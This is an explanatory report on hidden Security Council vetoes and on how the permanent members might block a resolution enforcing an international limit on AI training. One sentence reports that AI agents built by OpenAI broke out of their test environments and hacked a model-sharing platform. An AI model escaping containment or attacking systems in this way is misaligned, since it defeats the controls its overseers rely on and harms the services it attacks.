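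In March 2026 Security Council Report suggested that an impartial think tank or university start a list of veto threats, documenting them as systematically as possible through regular contact with Council members. It expected this to be hard work, but thought the list would show more precisely how the permanent members limit what the Council can do on particular subjects.

For each case, the organisation keeping the register would ask:

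- Did anyone produce a draft, and what did it contain?
- If there was no draft, what did its supporters have in mind?
- Which permanent member or members threatened a veto?
- If the threat was explicit, did it come in a closed Council meeting, a bilateral discussion or some other setting?
- If the threat was implicit, what exactly did the permanent member communicate?

Sources will sometimes disagree about whether a permanent member implied a veto, and the member may deny it. Security Council Report proposes explaining each disagreement individually in the register.

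These questions would establish that a threat occurred, but not that it changed anything. For that, the register would also need to record whether the draft otherwise had nine votes and what the sponsor did next. In 2003, for example, France explicitly threatened to veto the Iraq draft, but the sponsors probably lacked the nine votes that would have made a veto necessary.

A register compiled during the negotiations could settle this more easily than archives can. Before the sponsor changed the text, while nobody knew the result, its staff could ask each delegation how it intended to vote.

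### Coding an invented case

Suppose an elected member drafts a resolution on a civil war. The draft would impose an arms embargo and create an expert panel to monitor it for twelve months. Ten members, including the sponsor, say they will vote for it.

On 3 March, permanent member A tells the sponsor privately that it will vote against any embargo. Two days later, in closed consultations, permanent member B says that it has "serious difficulties" with the panel and will have to "consider all options". Two delegations take this as a veto threat, but a third does not, and B denies having made one. Meanwhile, an elected member complains about the panel's budget.

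The sponsor replaces the embargo with a call for restraint in arms sales, which the panel will monitor for only six months. The Council adopts the text by 12 votes to none, with A, B and one elected member abstaining. A register might contain these entries:

| Field | Permanent member A | Permanent member B |
|---|---|---|
| Provision opposed | Arms embargo | Expert panel |
| Type of threat | Explicit | Implicit and disputed |
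| Setting | Bilateral meeting | Closed consultations |
| Message | It would vote against any embargo | It had "serious difficulties" and would "consider all options" |
| Evidence | The sponsor's note of the meeting, which A does not dispute | Two delegations heard a threat; a third and B say there was none |
| Votes for the original draft | Ten | Ten |
| What the sponsor did | Removed the embargo | Halved the panel's term |
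| Other explanation | None reported | An elected member's concern about the budget |

The entry for A meets every condition for a hidden veto because the draft had enough votes and the sponsor removed a provision after an explicit threat. The entry for B should stay in the register with its disputed label. If it were deleted, a permanent member could remove a threat from the record by denying it. The entry should not be treated as proven, though, because it relies on two delegations' interpretation.

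The total number of threats depends on the counting rule, as the total number of cast vetoes does. This case has one threat if only undisputed threats count and two if disputed ones count too, so a published total should be a range. Either way, only one draft was affected, and the official veto count is zero.

Suppose the sponsor also wanted to refer the war to the International Criminal Court, but left the referral out of the draft because permanent member C always opposes them. C said nothing during the negotiations, so there is no message to record. The register could include the sponsor's explanation in a separate category for anticipated opposition, but only if somebody asked and the sponsor was willing to answer. Even a careful register would miss many cases of this kind, which may be the most common.

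The people supplying the information would also have their own interests. Sponsors can blame a threat for a draft that was failing anyway, and permanent members can deny threats that embarrass them. Diplomats might stop talking if the register published their accounts during negotiations, so it would probably have to delay publication. Permanent members might also respond by making vaguer threats, which would move cases from the explicit column to the implicit one without reducing obstruction.

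### Has anyone started?

Security Council Report repeated the proposal in April 2026, again describing it as something an institution "could undertake", and mentioned no project already under way. Its own accounts of individual negotiations contain much of the necessary information but do not record each threat in a standard form.

The nearest working example covers only the selection of the Secretary-General. 1 for 8 Billion's *UN Security Council straw polls* (2026) is a page for tracking the results of each round, though the campaign warns that it cannot guarantee their accuracy or completeness. In 2016 the campaign, then called 1 for 7 Billion, compiled the tallies from several government and media sources.

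Leaked tallies are unusually easy to check because all fifteen delegations hear the same numbers. A threat made in a bilateral meeting may be known to only two delegations, and they may have opposite reasons to talk about it.

### Published threats by US presidents

Veto threats by American presidents are much easier to study because presidents often announce them. The White House issues Statements of Administration Policy on bills before Congress. In some, it warns that the president would veto the bill, while in others it says only that senior advisers would recommend a veto. Researchers can compare the bill that drew the warning with the version Congress later passed.

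Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) examined threats and concessions in a sample of legislation from 1945 to 1992. Presidents seldom threatened to veto bills when their own party controlled Congress, but threats were much more common when the opposing party did, especially against important bills. Congress usually made some concession after a threat, and a concession made a veto less likely.

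Later work broadly supports the view that threats bring results. Hans Hassell and Samuel Kernell found in 2016 that veto threats helped presidents remove riders, the policy provisions that Congress attaches to spending bills. However, the public record is incomplete even in Washington. Richard Conley's 2003 study of George H. W. Bush's dealings with Congress used presidential papers to include threats the White House had made privately.

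These studies make it plausible that threats also win concessions in the Security Council, but the rates they report for presidents don't apply there. Threats might be more effective in the Council because it has no way to override a permanent member's veto, while Congress can override a president's with two-thirds majorities in both houses. But they might also be easier to dismiss, because a permanent member can retreat from a private threat almost unnoticed, while a president who backs down from a public one may lose credibility.

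Researchers also lack a comparable set of cases for the Council. They can list the bills before Congress and the public veto threats against them, but they usually learn of a threat in the Council only if someone discloses it. Suppose permanent members make 100 threats, of which 80 win concessions and 20 do not. If outsiders hear about a tenth of the successful threats and half of the unsuccessful ones, they will know of eight successes and ten failures. The apparent success rate would be 44 per cent instead of the true 80 per cent. If successful threats leaked more often than unsuccessful ones, the apparent rate would be too high.

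### Does the General Assembly's rule reward threats?

Under resolution 76/262, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 April 2022, a cast veto leads to an Assembly debate. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among its 83 co-sponsors. The Assembly also invites the Council to send it a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. Permanent members that cast the veto can speak first. They don't have to explain themselves, although through the end of 2025 all of them chose to speak.

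The rule requires the General Assembly to meet only after a permanent member casts a veto, so opposition to candidates in the 2026 straw polls has not triggered a meeting. A permanent member that expects criticism in the Assembly's debate therefore has an extra reason to stop a draft before the vote.

But the rule also makes a veto threat somewhat less believable, because a permanent member that would lose reputation by casting a veto will accept a stronger text, as in the earlier worked example. It would still veto a text far stronger than it could accept, but it would now rather make the sponsor withdraw the text, to avoid a debate before the whole UN membership. The sponsor gains a reason to insist on a vote, because a veto would bring about that debate. The rule could therefore lead to more hidden vetoes or fewer, depending on whether sponsors care more about publicity or about getting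 a weaker resolution adopted.

The effect is probably small either way. The Assembly had held debates under the rule 13 times by the end of 2025, but Security Council Report concludes that the rule has not curtailed the use of the veto. If permanent members do not much fear the debate, they have little extra reason to rely on threats to avoid it. The rule's exception for emergency special sessions has also exempted some vetoes on Ukraine and on Israel and the Palestinians.

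An earlier proposal, made in 2012 by Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland, would have gone further. It asked any permanent member casting a veto, or intending to, to explain itself in a document for all UN members. The five countries withdrew their draft after the permanent members strongly opposed it and the UN's top lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority. The proposal could have exposed some explicit threats, but a permanent member could have avoided explaining itself by saying it had not yet decided how to vote.

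## What a resolution enforcing an AI agreement would face

The Security Council does not appear to have voted on a resolution about artificial intelligence, and no permanent member had vetoed one by the end of October 2026. But the Council has discussed AI fairly often since 2023, and those discussions give some idea of how its permanent members would treat an attempt to enforce limits on it.

### Meetings and statements since 2023

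Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) dates the Council's work on AI from July 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first formal meeting on the subject during its month as president. Members have also hosted informal meetings on AI outside the Council's official programme, known as Arria-formula meetings.

| Date | Meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formal meeting convened by the United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks for peace and security |
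| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting hosted by Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Hate speech and disinformation |
| December 2024 | Formal meeting convened by the United States | AI and international peace |
| April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting hosted by France, Greece and South Korea | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI |
| September 2025 | Open debate convened by South Korea | AI and international peace |
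| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue | Using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing convened by France | Risks from the most advanced AI systems |
| 24 November 2026 | Public meeting | AI, drones and other new technology in war |

*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) counts the French briefing as only the second time AI was formally on the agenda, but that count leaves out the meetings of 2024 and 2025.

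The French briefing was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heads of both companies briefed the Council, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Amodei asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states check each other's commitments. In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked the Council to punish a state that broke its commitments.

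AI has also come up in the Council's presidential statements. In October 2024 members agreed on one about how scientific developments affect peace and security. On 11 September 2026 they were due to adopt one on counter-terrorism, the first in five years. The talks were reportedly tense, partly because of new wording on technology, according to *Security Council LIVE* (2026), UN News coverage republished by Global Issues. The coverage does not name the objectors, and any of the fifteen members could have held up the statement, so the episode is poor evidence of a hidden veto.

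*Aware but Unwired*, published on 9 September 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concludes that a new agenda item or subsidiary body on AI would require more consensus among the permanent members than exists. It recommends adapting what the Council already has, for example by holding regular briefings and adding AI to its work on particular countries.

The obstacle to a resolution enforcing an AI agreement is more political than legal. Nine votes are enough to add an agenda item, and no permanent member can veto that decision. The Council can also create some subsidiary bodies this way. In 1959 it set up a subcommittee on Laos despite a Soviet vote against it, after the Council's president ruled the decision procedural. But that subcommittee could do little more than receive documents and hear statements. A body with power to inspect data centres or oversee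 sanctions would need a substantive resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

Since then, members have worked informally through a new expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, according to a later page in the same series, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such a group can hear evidence but cannot require a state to do anything.

### Where the permanent members stand

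The United States and China took opposite positions at the September 2026 briefing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", much as he had told the Council a year earlier. The day before the briefing, President Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the General Assembly, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

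China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against major powers using their lead to pursue "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. This position supports shared rules in general but leaves open whether China would accept foreign inspectors in anybody's data centres, including its own. China might even see a ban on selling chips as the kind of hegemony Fu criticised.

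*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026), describes the positions of the other three permanent members. Russia said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide what controls to impose. It wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. Britain's foreign secretary called for safe systems, transparent companies and better protection against accidents. France went furthest, urging states to write rules together at the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global system of governance. It also has a stake in the technology, since President Emmanuel Macron said that week that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models.

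These positions can change when a new government takes office, as American policy on climate and security did in 2021. Under President Joe Biden, the United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024.

The disagreements extend beyond Washington and Beijing, as a General Assembly vote in late November 2026 shows. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The first figure is probably more reliable because of its source, but the difference doesn't affect the result.

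The draft covered only non-military uses of AI and would not bind anyone. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and the United Kingdom pointed out that it lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it pre-empted a separate UN process, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many states would support limits on AI, but it shows that governments that say they want international rules can still oppose a text because of who wrote it or where it was negotiated.

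### A breach of the agreement

Suppose a group of states, including all five permanent members, has agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one AI system. One party without a permanent seat hosts a training run well above the limit and refuses to let anyone inspect the data centre. Several governments want a resolution that finds the state in breach, demands inspections, and bans the sale of advanced AI chips to it until it complies.

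The resolution could fail at any of these stages:

| Stage | Who could stop it | What the public record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the breach on the agenda | Seven members that withhold their votes | A procedural vote if somebody insists on one, otherwise nothing |
| Choosing who writes the text | The expected penholder, if it declines and nobody replaces it | Nothing |
| Finding a threat to the peace | A permanent member, or seven members together | Nothing, if the sponsor removes the finding before the vote |
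| Negotiating the measures | A permanent member, or seven members together | Nothing, unless a draft or a diplomat's account leaks |
| Voting | A permanent member, or seven members together | Each member's vote, and a veto if the draft had nine in favour |
| Running the sanctions committee | Any one of the fifteen members | Usually nothing about who objected |
| Renewing the inspectors' mandate | A permanent member, or seven members together | A veto, if the sponsor calls a vote and has nine in favour |

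If each of the seven stages stopped one in five of the resolutions that reached it, about 21 of 100 attempts would survive. Of the 79 that failed, eight would fail at the vote and five at renewal, so at most 13 could appear in the veto count. The one-in-five rate is invented, and the stages are not independent. A determined permanent member would probably make its opposition known early, so even fewer resolutions would fail at the vote.

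### Agenda and penholder

Any UN member or the Secretary-General can bring a dangerous situation to the Council's attention. The sponsors of the meeting would need nine votes if a Council member objected. They might avoid a vote by raising the training run under an existing agenda item if the state already had one, as North Korea does.

A permanent member could not veto a Council meeting on AI, but it could make the meeting look pointless. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Untied Nations?* that some of the most consequential conflicts of the late twentieth century, including Vietnam and Afghanistan, either never reached the Council's agenda or met a veto or the threat of one. A government deciding whether to request a meeting on AI would consider that history and the consequences of annoying a permanent member that supplies its chips.

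The choice of penholder would depend on the state accused. The United States is the penholder on North Korea and Iran, so it would ordinarily draft a resolution on a breach by either. If the accused state had no established penholder, France would be an obvious candidate to draft the text because it convened the September briefing. By custom, it would show its draft to the United Kingdom and the United States first. If the United States replied that it would never accept UN inspectors in AI data centres, France might drop the draft, and neither the draft nor the reply would enter the record.

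An elected member could write the draft instead. Germany drafted one on climate and security in 2020 but did not put it to a vote because diplomats expected an American veto.

### Is a training run a threat to the peace?

Article 39 of the UN Charter requires the Council to determine that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" before it can impose measures under Chapter VII. Breaking an agreement is not automatically any of these. The resolution's sponsors would have to argue that the training run itself, or the refusal to allow inspections, was dangerous.

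The Council has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a threat to international peace and security. At a summit in January 1992, its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat, and in 2014 the Council made the same finding about the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Chesterman notes how flexible the Council's reading of the phrase became in the 1990s. France argued in September 2026 that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Liberia's ambassador said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council".

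The Center on International Cooperation lists five gaps in the Council's preparation, including the lack of a precedent for applying Article 39 to AI and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible. A foreign company might have carried out the training run on rented computers without the host government knowing how large the run was. The Council also has no regular source of technical advice, so the evidence might come mainly from the intelligence services of one or two members. After the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, other members would have reason to ask for more evidence.

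North Korea shows how this stage can weaken a text. In July 2006 it test-fired several ballistic missiles, and Japan, then an elected member, drafted a resolution imposing sanctions under Chapter VII. China said it would veto the draft. The Council instead unanimously adopted Resolution 1695, which did not mention Chapter VII. That October North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and within a week China voted for Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions under Chapter VII.

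North Korea's nuclear test left little doubt about what it had done, because seismologists around the world can detect an underground explosion. A breach of a limit on AI training might be harder to detect, since a large training run looks from outside like a data centre using a lot of electricity. A permanent member that wanted to delay a resolution could reasonably say that the facts were unclear. That might change after a serious accident or attack, but by then the resolution would be too late to prevent it.

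### Bargaining over inspections and chips

From 2006 to 2017 the Council repeatedly tightened its sanctions on North Korea, each time unanimously. The United States usually negotiated the text with China before the other members saw it, and China limited how far each set of measures went.

The bargaining over Resolution 2375 in September 2017 illustrates this. After North Korea's sixth nuclear test, a leaked American draft called for a complete oil embargo, an asset freeze on the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, and authority to use force to stop and search certain ships at sea. The resolution the Council adopted eight days after the test contained none of these provisions. It capped supplies of refined oil at two million barrels a year, held crude oil at its existing level and banned textile exports. In December another resolution cut the refined oil cap to 500,000 barrels.

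It is hard to say how much of this was a hidden veto. The United States may have asked for more than it expected to get, and the final text was still severe. But the resolution could not have passed without China's acquiescence. The sanctions also needed China's cooperation to work, because it was by far North Korea's most important buyer and supplier.

A similar exchange over AI might go badly. The United States could welcome a ban on selling chips to a rival but object to UN inspections, because the next request might be to inspect an American laboratory. China could support inspections in principle but object to the chip ban. If each insisted on removing the measure it disliked, the Council might unanimously adopt a resolution that expressed concern and asked the state to cooperate but contained neither measure. Alternatively, each might accept the measure it disliked to get the one it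 wanted. The two governments' public positions in 2026 do not show which outcome is more likely, because neither was discussing a particular state's breach of a particular agreement.

Even a strong demand for inspections might not produce any. Resolution 1718 demanded that North Korea return to the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. North Korea expelled the agency's remaining inspectors in 2009 and has not let them back. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, but it was facing a possible American invasion.

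### When the vote fails

The permanent members' agreement over North Korea broke down in public on 26 May 2022. North Korea had resumed testing long-range missiles, and the United States proposed a draft that would have cut the annual cap on the country's crude oil imports from four million barrels to three million and the cap on refined oil by a quarter. China and Russia vetoed it, while the other thirteen members voted in favour.

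These vetoes are particularly discouraging for anyone designing automatic penalties. China and Russia had both voted for the December 2017 resolution, which said that the Council "will take action" to restrict North Korea's oil further if it launched another missile of intercontinental range. North Korea launched one, and the two governments still vetoed the further restrictions. To keep a promise to act later, the Council has to pass a new resolution, which a permanent member can veto whatever it promised before. An AI agreement whose signatories promised to support sanctions after a breach would have the same weakness.

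A draft on weapons in outer space comes closer to AI in another respect, because it concerned a technology that a permanent member was suspected of developing. In early 2024 American officials said that Russia was working on a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Japan and the United States then drafted a resolution that affirmed the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons for that purpose. The draft contained no sanctions and accused nobody by name. Russia vetoed it on 24 April, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining.

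Russia called the draft a cynical ploy because it covered only weapons of mass destruction. Before the vote, Russia and China had proposed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in space. Seven members supported the amendment, one abstained, and seven, including the United States, opposed it, so it failed without a veto. A similar Russian draft failed by the same margin in May.

Russia had already accepted the rule by joining the treaty, and Vladimir Putin had publicly denied any plan to break it. If a resolution restating that rule could not pass, one that found a permanent member had broken a limit on AI and called for inspections would have very little chance. Its sponsors could still call a vote to put the refusal on record, as Japan and the United States did over space weapons.

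### The sanctions committee

If the Council adopted the resolution, it would normally create a committee of all fifteen members to run the sanctions. The committee would decide which companies to blacklist, whether a particular sale was allowed, and what to do about reported violations. These committees work by consensus, so any member could block any of its decisions, including the elected members, which have no veto in the Council.

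Committees often use a no-objection procedure. The chair circulates a request in writing, and it takes effect unless a member objects or places a "hold" on it by a deadline. A hold can last for months. The committee does not usually publish the name of the member responsible, although diplomats sometimes reveal it.

In June 2019 the United States and its allies asked the North Korea committee to declare that the country had exceeded its annual limit on refined oil through illegal transfers between ships. The December 2017 resolution would then have required other states to stop their deliveries. China and Russia placed the request on hold, saying they needed more information. The cap formally remained in force. They cast no veto, and the public learned about the hold only from diplomats and journalists.

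This would be a serious problem for restrictions on chips. A resolution would have to define an "advanced" chip, perhaps by the number of calculations it can perform each second, and designers might get round the definition within a year, so it would need regular revision. If the committee were responsible for revising it, a single member could block the changes and leave the sanctions aimed at obsolete chips, without ever opposing the sanctions themselves.

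The drafters could reduce the risk. Resolution 1718 referred to existing lists of prohibited technology that took effect unless the committee changed them within 14 days, so a deadlock left the lists in place. An AI resolution could similarly set a threshold that tightened every year by a fixed formula unless the committee agreed otherwise. A member's hold could then block an exception but not the tightening. The permanent members would first have to accept that default in the earlier negotiations, and one that planned to use the committee to slow enforcement would probably notice it and object.

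The committee would also need a chair. In 2026, a dispute over Iran left the Council's committees without chairs for many months, even though most of the sanctions they oversee were unrelated to the dispute.

### Renewal and the reverse veto

Sanctions without an end date stay in force until the Council adopts a resolution to lift them. Any permanent member can therefore keep them in force by vetoing that resolution, which lawyers call a "reverse veto". The prospect of a veto can be enough to keep sanctions in place. In December 2019 and again in 2021, China and Russia circulated drafts to relax some of the measures against North Korea, but never put either to a vote because the United States and its allies were opposed.

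The people who monitor the sanctions usually have no such protection. A panel of eight experts had reported on violations of the North Korea sanctions since 2009, under a mandate the Council renewed every year. Before the renewal vote in March 2024, Russia asked for the sanctions themselves to have an expiry date, and the other members would not agree. Russia then vetoed the renewal, which had 13 votes in favour, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. It had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

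The sanctions are still legally in force, but the UN no longer has a panel investigating breaches. Eleven countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. It can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate and other states are not obliged to cooperate with it.

If the AI resolution made the chip ban permanent but gave the inspectors a one-year mandate, a permanent member could leave the ban in place and end the inspections by vetoing their renewal. Giving both the same duration would prevent this, but a permanent member might then insist on a short one for both.

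The Council wrote Resolution 2231 of 2015 so that a veto could restore sanctions instead of blocking them. The resolution suspended UN sanctions on Iran under that year's nuclear agreement. If a party to the agreement complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in August 2025. A draft resolution to continue the suspension got only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September.

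This arrangement, known as "snapback", is probably the most useful model for an AI agreement, because the permanent members consent in advance and cannot use a veto to withdraw that consent when a breach occurs. But China and Russia maintain that the sanctions did not lawfully return, and in September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. The mechanism restored the sanctions in law but could not make the two countries carry them out. It also relied on having old sanctions to restore. A new AI agreement would have none, so the Council would first have to adopt penalties and suspend them.

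### Reasons to expect less resistance

The permanent members have imposed binding rules on every state when they feared the same threat. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004, requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control exports of related materials. The September 11 attacks were still recent, and investigators had just exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

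The five permanent members negotiated the text among themselves for months before the elected members received it. At China's request, the United States removed a reference to intercepting shipments at sea. The core obligations remained, and in 2022, despite the war in Ukraine, the Council extended the oversight committee's mandate until 2032.

AI could produce a similar fear. At the September briefing, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a limited deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The two governments can evidently agree on some AI issues while disagreeing about global governance. A resolution requiring states to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI to make weapons would closely resemble Resolution 1540,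 and no permanent member's position in 2026 clearly rules it out.

A resolution enforcing a limit on AI training would be harder to pass than Resolution 1540, because it would penalise a government for doing what the leading AI powers may still want to do themselves. Resolution 1540 is directed at non-state actors, and the permanent members gave up little by accepting it, since they already had nuclear weapons and export controls. Its committee encourages states to comply and helps them do so, but it cannot impose sanctions.

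The Council's response would depend heavily on which government the resolution targeted. North Korea was isolated in 2006, and over the next decade permanent members with different interests repeatedly agreed to sanction it. They might do the same to a small country that let a criminal group train a dangerous system. But isolation can end. By 2024 North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons, and Russia no longer treated it as a shared problem. A state with a large AI industry could offer a permanent member more in return for protection than North Korea could in 2006.

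Governments could also cut off the offending state's supply of advanced chips without a Council resolution, if the supplier governments agreed. Very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict some of these exports under their own laws. In the bargaining models, an alternative of this kind can also lead a veto holder to accept a stronger text. To inspect the state's data centres, however, the sponsors would need its consent, a resolution that it chose to obey, or an inspection clause that it had accepted when it joined the agreement.

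None of these arguments helps much if the state in breach is the United States or China. These two countries lead the development of frontier AI, so they are among the states most able to exceed a high limit, and either could veto an enforcement resolution against itself. Knowing this, sponsors would have little reason to draft one unless they wanted the publicity of a failed vote.
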